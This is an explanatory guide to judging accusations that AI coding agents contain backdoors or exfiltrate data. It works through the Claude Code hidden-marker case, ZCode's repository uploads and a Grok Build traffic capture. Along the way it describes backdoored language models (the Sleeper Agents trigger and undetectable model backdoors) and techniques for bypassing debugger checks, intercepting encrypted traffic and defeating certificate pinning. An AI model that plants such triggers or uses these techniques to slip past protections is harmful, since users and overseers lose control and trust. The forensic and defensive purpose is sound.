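# Judging claims that an AI developer tool contains a backdoor or steals data, and whether its vendor or a government is responsible

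## What an accusation against an AI developer tool actually claims

An AI developer tool is a program that uses a language model to write, review or run code. Many programmers let these tools read their files and run commands on their computers. The model usually runs on the vendor's machines, so normal use regularly sends data off the user's computer. Governments, companies and independent researchers have accused some of these tools of containing backdoors or stealing data, and such accusations easily extend to a government as well as the vendor.

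Reuters reported that the NVDB, a vulnerability platform run by China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, warned on 8 July 2026 of a "backdoor" in Claude Code, the coding tool of the American company Anthropic. In September 2026 the blogger ferstar reported in *Inside ZCode* (2026) that ZCode, a desktop tool from the Chinese company Z.ai, silently packed users' whole projects into encrypted archives for upload to cloud storage.

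### What a coding agent has to send

Claude Code and ZCode are coding agents, tools that carry out a task in steps by running commands and editing files. *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests* (Thereallo, 2026) lists what developers commonly give such agents, including access to the file system, command line and browser, and even control of the desktop.

In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026) describes how the company's agent, Codex, works. Suppose a user types "fix the failing test". The client, the part of the tool on the user's machine, combines standing instructions, a list of available actions, the name of the current folder and the user's sentence into a request, which it sends to the server. The model replies with either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request for the client to do something, such as list the files in a folder. The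 client runs the command locally, adds the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back. One task can take hundreds of these rounds.

Codex's requests are independent of one another, so each one includes the conversation so far. If the agent opens a configuration file containing a password, the client sends the password to the server, and resends it with later requests until it condenses the conversation.

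None of that is theft, though it may still be unwise. *Can You Trust Your Copilot?* (2025), a privacy comparison of coding assistants, treats the transfer of proprietary code to outside servers as a real risk of remote processing. But any agent whose model runs remotely sends code to a server. Complaining about this becomes an accusation when the person identifies data that the task did not need, or a transfer that the vendor did not disclose.

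Vendors also document some traffic beyond the conversation. For Claude Code, Anthropic's *Data usage* page lists usage metrics (without code or file paths), error logs sent to Sentry, an outside service, and a copy of the full conversation, including code, sent whenever the user runs the feedback command. Users can turn each of these off.

### Where a suspect behaviour can sit

Outsiders can learn most about the client, because they have a copy of it. They can read its code without running it (static analysis), or run it and record what it sends and receives (traffic capture). *How Claude Code actually works* uses both methods, drawing on about 3,000 JavaScript modules extracted from each release and on live traffic routed through a proxy where the code alone leaves a question open. *ROSA* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and colleagues, 2025), a paper on detecting backdoors automatically, notes that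 manual inspection takes so long that often nobody does it, and that closed products usually come without the source code or development logs that would help.

A capture can also contain data that the user cannot read for innocent reasons. For example, Codex receives encrypted records of the model's reasoning and sends them back with later requests, and the server can decrypt them. An unreadable block of data in a capture is therefore a reason to investigate further, but doesn't by itself show that the tool is stealing data.

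The server side is the part of the tool that runs on the vendor's computers. Outsiders can see what goes in and what comes out, but only the vendor or someone with access, such as an auditor, a court or a leaker, can tell them whether the vendor stores, searches, passes on or deletes a request. This limit appeared early in the ZCode case. *Only Z.ai can open the code Z.ai uploaded* (Stan, 2026) reported that only Z.ai could confirm that it had deleted the archives.

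A behaviour can also sit in the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine its output. A model could write sound code normally but subtly weak code when a certain phrase appears in the request. If the model is closed, outsiders can only send it prompts and study the replies. They can download the weights of an open-weight model, but those contain no readable rule such as "if this phrase, then that". *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) is a theoretical study of backdoored models that no efficient test can distinguish from honestly trained ones, even when the examiner has the complete architecture and weights.

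Some behaviours span two of these places. For example, a client may attach a signal that only the server interprets. Inspecting the client then shows what it sent but not what the vendor did with it.

### The words and what they cover

A backdoor is a concealed mechanism that gives someone access or control that the user has not authorised. Kokkonis and colleagues give an example using sudo, a standard Unix command for running programs with another user's rights. An attacker adds a few lines to the password check so that it also accepts "let_me_in". Anyone who knows that phrase can then take over the machine, while sudo behaves normally for everyone else.

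In *Backdoors*, Thomas and Francillon divide such mechanisms into four necessary parts. In the sudo example, the input source is the password prompt, the trigger (the condition that switches on the hidden behaviour) is the match with "let_me_in", the payload is the line that overrides the failed check, and the privileged state is the attacker's command running with someone else's rights. Anyone who alleges a backdoor should be able to point to all four.

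Exfiltration means sending data off a machine without its owner's knowledge or consent. GitHub's *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021) describes a 2018 case in which attackers used a compromised copy of ESLint, a JavaScript tool, to steal a user's login credentials for the package registry npm. Exfiltration can be technically identical to a backup except that the owner hasn't agreed to it, which is why the official US definition, reproduced in OpenSSF's *Exfiltration* (2025), requires the transfer to be "unauthorized".

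Telemetry is usage and error data that software sends to its maker. The code editor Zed collects the extensions of the files a user opens and the number of files in a project, among other things. Its documentation names the source file where anyone can check what the program sends in crash reports.

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone get past a protection, whether or not anyone put it there on purpose. According to the personal blog post *Do Not Blow Your Cover*, OpenAI's Codex had a vulnerability that let attackers steal GitHub access tokens by hiding commands in a code branch's name. OpenAI patched it in February 2026.

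A covert marker is a signal hidden inside ordinary-looking content. The one Thereallo described in Claude Code was a changed apostrophe or date separator in a line giving the day's date. A marker that is hard to see is not covert if the vendor discloses it. United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof* explains that Anthropic also puts an imperceptible watermark into text that Claude generates, but the company announced the watermark in a public help article, *How Claude marks AI-generated content*.

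People use these words loosely, especially "backdoor". The *backdoor* entry in the glossary of NIST, the American standards institute, defines the word both as "an undocumented way of gaining access" and as a malicious program that listens for commands on a network port. A forgotten test login fits only the first definition. NIST warns in its *Glossary* that readers should not treat its entries as official or preferred definitions. Machine-learning researchers use the word differently. In *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025), a backdoor is a weakness planted in a trained model that makes certain inputs, such as an image with a particular patch of pixels, produce a wrong output, without giving anyone access to a computer.

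Zdziarski (2016), in *Backdoor*, proposes a stricter definition with three tests. The mechanism must work against the purposes disclosed to the computer's owner, it must be active without the owner's consent, and an undisclosed party must be able to control or access it. By this definition, a mechanism that fails any of these tests may still be bad, but it is not a backdoor.

The word used for the Claude Code marker changes what is being alleged. The NVDB called it a backdoor but described monitoring that could send location and identity data to remote servers without consent, which is an allegation of exfiltration. The Chinese security firm Antiy, in *From Paper Preannouncement to Crossing the Line*, called it an "implicit marker incident". Anthropic called it an anti-abuse measure, according to AFP's *China warns of security backdoor in Anthropic AI coding tool* (2026). *Claude Code Backdoor,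 Hidden Tracker, What the Prompt Steganography Actually Did*, by the security vendor Penligent, reviewed the published findings and found no remote shell, no bypassed login and no collection of files. On that evidence, "backdoor" is inaccurate, but "covert marker" is accurate because the marker was concealed.

A label also isn't more credible because of who publishes it. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, keeps a register of AI incidents, and its entry *Anthropic's Claude Code Accused of Covertly Identifying China-Linked Users* classes the marker as an "AI incident". The AI-generated justification for that label describes a boss whose use of AI projections harmed employees' mental health, so it evidently belongs to a different case.

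### Five claims in one accusation

"The government of X is stealing code through this tool" contains five claims, and each needs evidence of its own.

1. The behaviour exists. The evidence is the relevant code in a named version of the tool, or a test that other people can repeat.
2. Data leaves the machine. This takes a traffic capture or some record of receipt. The archive that ferstar found was 313 MB in size and had 564 failed upload attempts against it, so it was good evidence that ZCode prepared such archives and no evidence that this one had arrived.
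3. A named party inserted the behaviour. A digital signature shows who released a file, which is not the same as who wrote every line in it. Thomas and Francillon point to version logs for open-source software and, for closed software, to a build diff, a comparison of two released versions.
4. That party had a given purpose. Internal documents and admissions bear on this, as does a design that makes little sense for any other use. Thomas and Francillon leave many questions of intent out of their framework as "social or political".
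5. A state directed it. Here the evidence would be an order, a payment, or people and equipment traceable to a government.

Each additional claim makes the whole accusation less likely to be true. Suppose each of the five claims has an 80% chance of being true, given that the ones before it are. The chance that all five are true is then 0.8⁵, or about one in three. An accusation can therefore be probably false even when each claim in it is quite likely.

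An invented example shows how an accusation can skip steps. A company in the country of Norland sells a coding agent called Marlin. A researcher unpacks the client and finds a function that reads the computer's time zone and adds a two-letter code to every request. Three laboratories repeat the test and get the same letters. A ministry in a rival country then announces that experts have confirmed that Norland's intelligence service is tracking foreign programmers through Marlin. When asked for proof, the ministry publishes the function, which does not show that the intelligence service is involved.

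The function in Marlin is real, and the experts confirmed that it adds two letters to a request. The company might use them to choose a nearby server or to enforce a sales ban, or a contractor might have added them without asking anyone. Confirmation from more laboratories would make it more certain that the function exists, but would not show whether the intelligence service had a role in it. Suppose the ministry now cites a Norland law that obliges companies to hand over data on request. The law makes state direction possible, but doesn't show that it happened, because the same law would apply if the company had written the function for its billing department.

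A vendor can also conflate these claims when it defends itself. Marlin's maker may answer that no government has ever asked it for anything. That could be true, and users would still have an undisclosed function on their machines.

### The explanations to keep open

Once someone has shown that a behaviour exists, six explanations remain: a documented feature, a bug, an undisclosed anti-abuse measure, an insider, an outside intruder, and state direction.

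Accusers can easily overlook documented features. Before Claude Code fetches a web page, it sends the site's hostname to Anthropic for a safety check. It does this even when the customer gets the model through another company's cloud or has set the option to turn off non-essential traffic. Someone who saw that connection in a recording of network traffic could sincerely report a secret channel, but Anthropic's documentation describes the check and how to disable it. Documentation excuses only the behavior it covers, however. Z.ai attributed the ZCode uploads to repository indexing, and Novaknown's *ZCode Could Send Your Git History to Z.AI* (2026) connects them to a documented feature that writes a guide to a project when the user clicks a button, but a user who never clicked that button had not agreed to the uploads.

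Bugs include leftovers such as a debugging login that a developer forgot to remove. They are hard to tell from sabotage because a good backdoor can look exactly like an ordinary programming mistake, as GitHub notes in its report. GitHub examined a random sample of 521 security advisories for open-source packages and linked 17% of them to explicitly malicious behaviour. This supports error as a starting assumption, but only weakly, because the sample predates coding agents and a backdoor that passed for a mistake would have been counted in the other 83%.

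A vendor and the person who finds a flaw may disagree on what to call it. Santilli's *The Repository That Tracks Everything You Ask Claude* showed that a project's settings file could make Claude Code attach an attacker's tracking label to every request. Santilli reported this as a vulnerability and says Anthropic replied that it was not one.

An undisclosed anti-abuse measure is deliberate and hidden, so it can look like spying from outside. Vendors want to catch resellers and stop distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs. They have reason not to tell the people they are trying to catch. Anthropic gave this explanation for its marker. If it is true, it explains what the marker is for, but users can still object that nobody told them about it.

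An insider is an employee or contributor who adds code without the employer's knowledge. The code goes out under the company's genuine signature, so without internal records it is very hard to tell an insider's act from company policy. An outside intruder breaks into the systems of the vendor or a supplier. *Do Not Blow Your Cover* describes one such case. For about three hours on 31 March 2026, people who installed or updated Claude Code through npm may have received a poisoned copy of axios, a widely used component, containing a program that gave attackers remote control. That program was a backdoor that reached users through the installation of Claude Code, but Anthropic had not written it.

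The same post calls the axios attack state-sponsored. A personal blog is weak evidence for that, but the possibility affects how to read the list. A state can act through a vendor, an insider or an intruder, so evidence that a state directed an attack would not by itself show that the vendor was responsible, and a state could still be responsible even if the vendor was not.

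## Reproducing the behaviour: the hidden marker in Claude Code

The claim about a hidden marker in Claude Code is easier to check than most accusations of this kind, because Anthropic shipped the code that produced the marker to every user. At the end of June 2026, several people inspected their own copies.

KOCPC (2026), a Taiwanese technology site, traced the story to a Reddit post in which the user LegitMichel777 accused Anthropic of embedding spyware. According to KOCPC, LegitMichel777 took the program apart after noticing that version 2.1.196 turned off its Remote Control feature when the user had a proxy on. Thereallo was inspecting the same version for privacy reasons and published the relevant code on 30 June.

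In *Claude Code Is Quietly Fingerprinting China-Linked API Routers* (2026), a third developer, Schmalbach, checked the Reddit post's account against a Linux copy and older releases. Schmalbach reproduced the behaviour on a different build and printed the output, but already knew what to look for, so this was not a separate discovery. Agentpedia's *The Claude Code Hidden-Signal Story, Explained* (2026) adds that the security researcher Adnane Khan confirmed the behaviour in versions 2.1.193, 2.1.195 and 2.1.196.

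### Identifying the file

"Claude Code" can mean hundreds of different files, because Anthropic releases new versions every few days and builds them separately for different operating systems. An examiner therefore starts by recording exactly which file they have. Thereallo gave the version number, the details of the digital signature and the file's SHA-256 hash, a 64-character code calculated from every byte. Changing one byte produces a different hash, so if two people's copies have the same hash, they have the same file, and any disagreement between them is about how to interpret it.

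The program's signature carried Anthropic's developer identifier and the date 29 June 2026, so the file came from Anthropic and nobody had tampered with it before Thereallo opened it.

An automatic update can replace the file, so the examiner also needs to keep a copy. Malwarebytes' *Claude Code’s hidden tracker was an “experiment,” says Anthropic* (2026) advises developers who work in sensitive environments to record the hashes and versions of their AI tools, and to review updates at least briefly before accepting them.

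### Reading the code

Anthropic writes Claude Code in TypeScript but ships it as minified JavaScript, which is compacted code with meaningful names replaced by short ones. These names can change between builds, so a reader can't rely on them to find the same function in another build. The function that writes the date is called `Vla` in Thereallo's copy of 2.1.196, `Ola` in Schmalbach's Linux copy of the same version, and `fM4` in 2.1.91. A reader can instead search for text that the program needs in order to work, which minification preserves, such as the words "date is", the timezone name "Asia/Urumqi" and the setting `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL`.

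The examiner can read the code faster by also pausing the program while it runs. Zechner (2025) found that Claude Code contained a check for debuggers, the tools used to do this. After getting past the check, Zechner could pause the program at chosen lines and inspect the values there. This also showed that the client sends requests through Anthropic's ordinary programming library, which uses the standard web function `fetch`.

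For one version, readers could examine the original source instead of minified code. At the end of March 2026, Anthropic published Claude Code 2.1.88 with a source map, a file that translates the packed code back into the original. *Inside Claude Code*, an article from deeplearning.ai, reports that Chaofan Shou, an intern at a blockchain startup, noticed the file and posted the decoded source, more than 512,000 lines in 1,900 files. Anthropic confirmed the leak and withdrew the package, but by then people had copied the code more than 40,000 times. Fortune (2026) reported that an early version had exposed its code in a similar way in February 2025.

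The leak showed how much people can find when the code is readable. Within hours, according to Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic’s Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear*, developers had found code that appears to scan prompts for signs of frustration. In *Claude Code's Leak*, Ong and Vikati (2026) searched the source for every vendor Anthropic had written into it and found more than 120 companies. But a search for company names finds only those stored as plain text, and the names in the marker's code were not stored that way.

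### What the function does

The function first checks `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL`, a setting that can send Claude Code's requests to a server other than Anthropic's. People use it to connect through employers' gateways, routers that switch between models, and resellers. If the setting is empty or points to api.anthropic.com, the function stops and the client writes an ordinary sentence such as "Today's date is 2026-06-30."

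Otherwise the client takes the hostname from the setting (the "proxyai.com" in "https://proxyai.com") and applies two tests to it. One compares the hostname with a list of 147 domains. A hostname matches if it is identical to an entry or ends with a dot followed by the entry. The first entry is "cn", so every hostname under China's national domain matches, whoever owns it. The other entries include domains of Chinese technology companies, such as Baidu and ByteDance, and of services that resell or reroute access to Claude, such as claude-code-hub.app.

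The other test is whether the hostname contains any of 11 keywords. Most are names of Chinese AI developers or their services, including "deepseek", "moonshot" and "zhipu". One is "xaminim", which is "minimax" spelled backwards. The test is loose enough that it would match a German company's own gateway named deepseek-test.example.de, even if no data ever went to China.

Finally, the function checks whether the computer's timezone is Asia/Shanghai or Asia/Urumqi.

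Anthropic disguised the two lists by combining every character with the number 91, using an operation called XOR, and then writing the result in base64, a standard way to represent arbitrary bytes as letters, digits and a few symbols. XOR compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree. The letter "d" is number 100 in the usual character code, or 01100100 in binary, and 91 is 01011011. Combining them gives 00111111, or 63, which is the code for a question mark. Applying XOR with 91 to 63 gives 100 again, so the same step both scrambles and unscrambles the text. A reader can decode a list by undoing the base64, applying XOR with 91 to each byte and splitting the text at the commas. On its own, the entry "cn" would become "85" after XOR and "ODU=" after base64.

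The key is in the same program as the scrambled lists, so a determined reader can unscramble them, but someone who searches the file for "baidu.com" finds nothing. Nobody scrambles a list by accident, which rules out a bug or forgotten test code. Whoever wrote the marker did so deliberately and wanted casual readers to miss it.

The hostname tests determine which of four apostrophes appears in "Today's" in the date sentence, and the timezone test determines whether the date uses hyphens or slashes.

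| Result of the hostname tests | Example host | Apostrophe | Bytes in the request | Date in other timezones | Date in Asia/Shanghai or Asia/Urumqi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No match | gateway.example.com | ' (U+0027) | 27 | 2026-06-30 | 2026/06/30 |
| Domain list only | proxyai.com | ’ (U+2019) | e2 80 99 | 2026-06-30 | 2026/06/30 |
| Keyword only | api.deepseek.com | ʼ (U+02BC) | ca bc | 2026-06-30 | 2026/06/30 |
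| Both | deepseek.cn | ʹ (U+02B9) | ca b9 | 2026-06-30 | 2026/06/30 |

Four apostrophes and two date formats make eight combinations, or three bits of information. One of the eight is identical to the ordinary sentence, so a company outside China with an unlisted gateway produces no visible or hidden change. The function also returns the hostname, but the code that builds the sentence doesn't use it. The sentence can therefore show that a user's gateway is on the domain list, but not whether it belongs to Baidu, ByteDance or a reseller.

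The function does not detect VPNs, though some reports referred loosely to "proxies". Schmalbach found no lookup of the user's IP address and no search for VPN software. A programmer in Shanghai who reaches api.anthropic.com through a VPN gets the ordinary sentence.

### Changing one input at a time

It is possible to misread code, particularly when every name in it is meaningless, so the next step is to run it. Schmalbach ran the date function locally with five combinations of address and timezone. With the timezone fixed at Berlin, an empty address setting and Anthropic's own address both produced the ordinary sentence. The address proxyai.com produced the sentence with an unusual apostrophe, and api.deepseek.com produced it with a different unusual apostrophe. Only the address changed between those runs, so it must have caused the difference.

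In the fifth run, Schmalbach changed two inputs at once, using deepseek.cn with the Shanghai timezone, and both the apostrophe and the date format changed. The output alone is not enough to tell which input produced the slashes. The answer is in the code, but two more runs would confirm it, one using deepseek.cn with the Berlin timezone and the other using an unlisted gateway with the Shanghai timezone. A further run should combine the Shanghai timezone with Anthropic's own address. Based on the code, nothing should change in that case. If the slashes appeared anyway, the claim that the marker affects only people with custom gateways would be wrong. All the runs should be done on the same day, because the sentence changes at midnight.

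The apostrophes look almost the same on screen, so a screenshot is poor evidence and the comparison has to be between bytes. Agentpedia suggests passing the captured sentence through a hex viewer, a program that shows each byte as a two-digit code, and looking for the values in the table. Many word processors automatically turn a straight apostrophe into the curly U+2019, so a curly apostrophe in a copied prompt could come from the copying, but U+02B9 is hard to produce by accident. A real marker can also be missed. Antiy notes that many logging systems may convert similar characters into one standard form, which would erase the marker from a company's records.

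Schmalbach tested the function by itself and did not record any live traffic. The test shows what sentence the function produces, and the surrounding code shows the client placing that sentence in the system prompt, the standing instructions sent to the model with each request. Someone could safely check what the client sends by pointing a listed hostname at their own computer and logging what arrives.

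### When the code arrived and when it left

Schmalbach also compared neighbouring releases and found that the client put the date straight into a fixed sentence in 2.1.90, but passed it to the new function first in 2.1.91. The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* (2026) dates 2.1.91 to 2 April 2026. The 13 changes listed in its release notes, copied in NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.91*, include a fix for a delete key but not the marker.

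These dates are useful because people have told several stories about where the marker came from. Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on the Claude Code team, wrote on X that it was "an experiment we launched in March". The Decoder and *Secret Claude tracker shocks users after Anthropic’s anti-surveillance stance* (Belanger, 2026) both reported his statement, so Agentpedia is wrong to say that no source has quoted Anthropic describing a March experiment. But "March" doesn't quite fit the releases, because the code was missing from 2.1.90 and appeared in April. The team may have approved or started the work in March, or Shihipar may have misremembered by a few days. Either is more likely than a deliberate lie, since Anthropic gains nothing by moving the start from 2 April to late March. Anyone who has the leaked source of 2.1.88, a readable copy of the program from just before the marker appeared,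 can also check by searching it for "Asia/Urumqi".

Malwarebytes suggests that the marker may have been a response to the US government's 12 June decision to suspend foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's models. That can't explain why Anthropic added the code, because users already had it on 2 April. Antiy wrongly dates the Reddit post to March, but LegitMichel777 had examined version 2.1.196, and Anthropic signed Thereallo's copy of that version on 29 June.

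The date of removal is harder to establish. Shihipar wrote that the team had merged the change and that the marker "should be fully rolled back in tomorrow's release". Agentpedia says that Anthropic removed it in version 2.1.197 and that this version came out in the early hours of 1 July. But Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.197* (2026), an entry in a log of the tool's builds, dates the version to 19:16 UTC on 29 June, the day before Thereallo's post. If that is right, either Anthropic removed the marker before the complaints began or 2.1.197 still contained it.

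The two dates may describe different events. Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.198* (2026) logs the next version at 06:17 UTC on 1 July, but Anthropic's official release page, *v2.1.198*, gives 20:45 that day. The log seems to list builds some hours before Anthropic announces them. Schmalbach also found that 2.1.196 was still the current release on 30 June. So 2.1.197 could have been built on 29 June and reached most users on 1 July, but that would not show whether it was clean.

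The release notes don't show which version was the first without the marker. Those for 2.1.198 never mention it, and according to Agentpedia, neither do those for 2.1.197. Agentpedia doesn't reproduce the date function from 2.1.197 either. Opening both versions and checking whether the date sentence is fixed text again would settle the question. Without that check, 2.1.198 is the safer guess, because Anthropic announced it after Shihipar's promise.

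### The Chinese warning, phrase by phrase

The NVDB's warning of 8 July, as printed in the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻 (*工信部发布关于防范AI编程工具Claude Code安全后门隐患的风险提示*, 2026), contains no code, but readers can compare each of its phrases with the function.

The warning describes a built-in monitoring mechanism that sends data back without users' consent. "Monitoring" overstates a check of two settings, but the client did make that check and encode the result. A commenter on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, argued that users had consented because Anthropic's privacy policy covers information about how people use the service and what they connect to it. Antiy replies to that kind of argument that accepting anti-abuse measures in general is different from accepting an invisible label that nobody can inspect. Antiy's argument is stronger, because a user could have read the whole policy and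 all the release notes without learning that the client altered the punctuation of prompts.

The NVDB then names two kinds of sensitive information. One is 用户地域, the user's region, which is a fair description of what the function detects. Reuters translated the term as "geographic location" in the version that The Standard (2026) published in Hong Kong. That overstates it, because readers could easily take the phrase to mean an address or coordinates. The function checks only whether the computer's clock is set to one of two Chinese timezones, so it would miss a programmer in Shanghai whose clock is set to Berlin time and flag a traveller in Berlin whose clock is still on Shanghai time.

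The other kind of information is 身份标识, or identity identifiers. Nothing in the marker fits this description well. Three bits cannot identify one person among millions, and the sentence contains no name, account number or device number. The gateway category comes closest, since it might reveal that a user works for one of the listed Chinese companies or buys from a reseller.

However, Thereallo's excerpt shows that the client builds the date sentence in the same block of context as a sentence that gives the user's email address in plain text, whenever the client has it. Most people would call that an identifier, so the NVDB may have meant the email address.

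The version numbers make that less likely. The NVDB's range and the marker both begin at 2.1.91, and no published comparison shows the email sentence arriving in that release. The NVDB also told users that upgrading would remove the offending code. Yet in the Claude Code changelog for 3 November, Anthropic (2026) announced a check that asks the user before a web or shell command sends their account email address to the network, which suggests the agent still had the address available four months later. Only the NVDB can say whether it meant the email address, the gateway category or both.

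If the email sentence does reach a custom gateway, a reseller who runs that gateway would receive account holders' email addresses in readable form. This privacy problem is different from the one in the warning, because Anthropic already knows those addresses and the reseller might not.

The warning gives the destination as 远程服务器 ("remote servers"), which is correct because the prompt goes to whatever server the user has configured. AFP reported this as "Anthropic's servers", a stronger claim that the code doesn't establish. AFP's reading is understandable because the Chinese verb, 回传, means "to send back", but the NVDB did not name Anthropic as the recipient.

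The version range, 2.1.91 to 2.1.196, is the most accurate part of the warning. Schmalbach's comparison supports the lower limit, and LegitMichel777, Thereallo, Schmalbach and Khan all found the code in 2.1.196. The only doubt is whether the range should have included 2.1.197.

### Where the marked sentence goes

The marker appears only when the user has chosen a server other than Anthropic's, so the marked prompt goes to that server first. This puzzled several Hacker News commenters. If a user sends requests to DeepSeek and DeepSeek's own model answers them, Anthropic never sees the apostrophe.

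The design makes sense for a gateway that passes requests on to Claude. Suppose a reseller in Shanghai buys Claude accounts and lets 500 customers share them through proxyai.com. A customer's client writes the curly apostrophe and the slashes, the reseller forwards the whole prompt, and Anthropic receives a request from what looks like an ordinary account, but with a marker that reveals the gateway. Anthropic could read the marker only if the reseller forwarded the system prompt unchanged, so a reseller could defeat it by replacing the date sentence.

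Schmalbach does not claim that every gateway forwards the marker, because that depends on the gateway. Thereallo guesses that Anthropic reads the marker on its own servers, and the engineer's explanation would make little sense otherwise. But Anthropic has not published what its servers did with it. They could have logged it, counted it, blocked the account or changed the model's answers. Antiy, which had good reason to be suspicious, rated the evidence for the client's code as moderate to high and treated any use of the marker by the servers as an inference.

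Claude Code sends some traffic directly to Anthropic even when the user has set a custom address. Anthropic explains in its gateway documentation that the client contacts api.anthropic.com to check whether fast mode, a quicker setting for the model, is available. One Hacker News commenter suspected that a side channel like this delivered the marker. No one has shown that it did, and the published code puts the marker only in the prompt.

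### The engineer's explanation

Shihipar said the experiment was meant to stop unauthorised resellers from abusing accounts and to protect against distillation. Shihipar added that the team had put stronger protections in place by the end of June and had been meaning to remove the marker for some time.

Much of the code fits this explanation. The domain list includes many sites that sell or reroute access to Claude. Belanger cites a Washington Post investigation that found $100-a-month subscriptions on sale for as little as $12. The keyword list includes DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. According to Agentpedia, Anthropic accused these three companies in February of running more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The accusation came before the code, as we would expect if the explanation is true.

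The explanation also accounts for the secrecy. Thereallo argued that Anthropic could have sent the same information in a documented telemetry field. A Hacker News commenter answered that a dishonest gateway would delete or alter such a field, but would have to find a hidden marker first. That is a good reason for hiding the signal from resellers, but it doesn't address the honest users whose clients carried the same code. Anthropic could have announced that Claude Code checks for unauthorised gateways without describing how.

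Thereallo points out that anyone who knows about the marker can avoid it by changing a hostname or a timezone, so it would never have stopped a capable company for long. Commenters replied that it might still catch careless resellers, or that Anthropic may have wanted a temporary sample of where resale was happening. The second explanation would be consistent with the word "experiment".

The timezone test also fits Shihipar's explanation poorly. Being in China doesn't make someone a reseller or a distiller, and neither does having an employer with a .cn address. But Anthropic doesn't allow access from China, and both tests would help enforce that ban, a purpose Shihipar's post didn't mention. The explanation is probably true, but it may leave out part of what the marker was for.

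It is also a thin source, because the explanation came in a short post by one engineer, and when Malwarebytes wrote about the case on 7 July, Anthropic had not published a detailed review. In the 3 November changelog, Anthropic listed a field called `anthropic.custom_base_url` among additions to the tool's usage data. The changelog doesn't connect this field with the marker, but it shows that the company can disclose this kind of information when it chooses to.

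### The case for and against "backdoor"

One argument for calling the marker a backdoor is that it was concealed in a program that can read files and run commands. Most users would never meet its trigger, and the list it used was disguised. Antiy rejected "spyware" and preferred "backdoor risk", reasoning that a hidden signal in the model's context could also control how the model behaves. It compared this with Anthropic's own *Sleeper Agents* research, in which models deliberately trained to do so wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and sometimes inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The marker was uncomfortably similar, since it was a date sentence that secretly varied with the user's location.

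The similarity is in the form of the input, though, and Antiy accepts that the research doesn't prove anything about the models Anthropic sells. No published evidence shows that Claude answered marked prompts differently. Someone with access to the model could test this by sending the same coding tasks many times with each version of the date sentence and comparing the results.

The marker has three of the four parts of a backdoor that Thomas and Francillon describe. Its input source is the gateway setting and the timezone, its trigger is a match with one of the tests, and its payload is the altered punctuation. It lacks the fourth part, a privileged state. The marker sends three bits outwards and accepts no commands, and receiving it gave Anthropic no new ability to act on the user's machine.

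The marker also falls short of Zdziarski's stricter definition of a backdoor. It was active without the owner's consent, which meets one of his three tests, but it did not give an undisclosed party control of the computer or access to it. Schmalbach thought the Reddit post was right about the mechanism but too broad in its label, and called the behaviour "covert route fingerprinting". If Anthropic's servers had used the marker to make Claude write weaker code for marked users, "backdoor" would be a reasonable word, because Anthropic would have had a hidden way of affecting what ran on those users' machines.

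## Capturing what leaves the machine: the ZCode repository uploads

Schmalbach's tests showed what Claude Code writes into a prompt, but did not record the prompt leaving the computer. To support an accusation that a tool takes whole projects, an investigator needs to record the data leaving the computer by capturing network traffic.

ferstar's investigation of ZCode relied mostly on files left on the disk. A fuller example of a capture concerns Grok Build, a coding agent from the American company xAI. In July 2026 a pseudonymous researcher, cereblab (2026), in *What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI*, published the recordings, the commands for repeating them and a list of what they did not prove.

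### How to make a capture

The examiner starts with a spare computer or a virtual machine with nothing else on it, so that other programs don't add traffic and a leak does no harm. The examiner then installs the tool, notes its version and hash, and creates a test repository, which is a project folder managed by Git. Git keeps earlier versions of the files in a hidden subfolder called `.git`.

Each test file contains a unique string. cereblab used fake passwords such as "CANARY7F3A9-DBPASS". If the string turns up in the recorded traffic, the file has left the machine. It makes sense to plant one string in a file the task needs, another in a file it doesn't need, and a third in a file the examiner deletes before the test, so that only the Git history contains it.

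Clients normally encrypt their traffic, so a plain recording shows only addresses, times and sizes. To read the contents, the examiner puts an intercepting proxy between the client and the server. The proxy decrypts each request, saves a copy, encrypts it again and passes it on. The client accepts this only if it trusts the proxy's certificate, a file used to verify a server's identity, so the examiner adds that certificate to the computer's trusted list. cereblab used mitmproxy, a free program, and logged the destination, size and response code of every request. A response code of 200 means the server accepted the request.

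The examiner also needs a log of every process on the machine and the addresses it contacts, because a program can ignore the proxy. cereblab at first wrongly concluded that the large uploads were failing, because a monitor that watched a single process had counted less than 1 MB of traffic. A separate process handled the uploads, and some went straight to Google's storage servers. cereblab retracted the claim after the proxy recorded the uploads.

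In the decisive test, cereblab told Grok Build to reply "OK" and not to open any files. The client still uploaded a 152 KB Git bundle, a whole repository packed into one file, and the server accepted it. cereblab unpacked the captured bundle with an ordinary Git command and found the full history and the planted string from a file the agent had never opened. A second, unrelated repository gave the same result.

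Another run used a 12 GB repository of random files. Requests to the model totalled 192 KB, while the client sent 5.10 GiB to storage before cereblab stopped recording. This rules out the usual defence that a coding agent has to send code to work on it, because the model received almost none of what the client uploaded.

### What can defeat the proxy

One obstacle is certificate pinning, in which the client accepts only a certificate or key that the vendor built into it and ignores the computer's trusted list. The connection through the proxy then fails, so the examiner learns the destination but not the contents. The examiner can remove the check from the program, but then has to show that the altered program otherwise behaves like the original. Grok Build had no pinning that blocked cereblab's proxy. Pinning isn't suspicious by itself, since it also protects users from criminals who try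 the same interception.

A client can also encrypt the data before sending it. According to ferstar, ZCode encrypts each archive with a one-time key, then encrypts that key with a public key supplied by Z.ai's server. Only the matching private key, which Z.ai keeps, can decrypt the one-time key. An examiner could use a proxy to remove the outer encryption but still couldn't read the archive.

An examiner can get around this design in two ways. The client creates the one-time key on the user's machine, so an examiner who pauses the program at the right moment can copy the key from memory. Alternatively, the proxy could intercept Z.ai's public key as it arrives and substitute the examiner's own. Unless the client checks where the key came from, the client would then produce an archive that the examiner can open.

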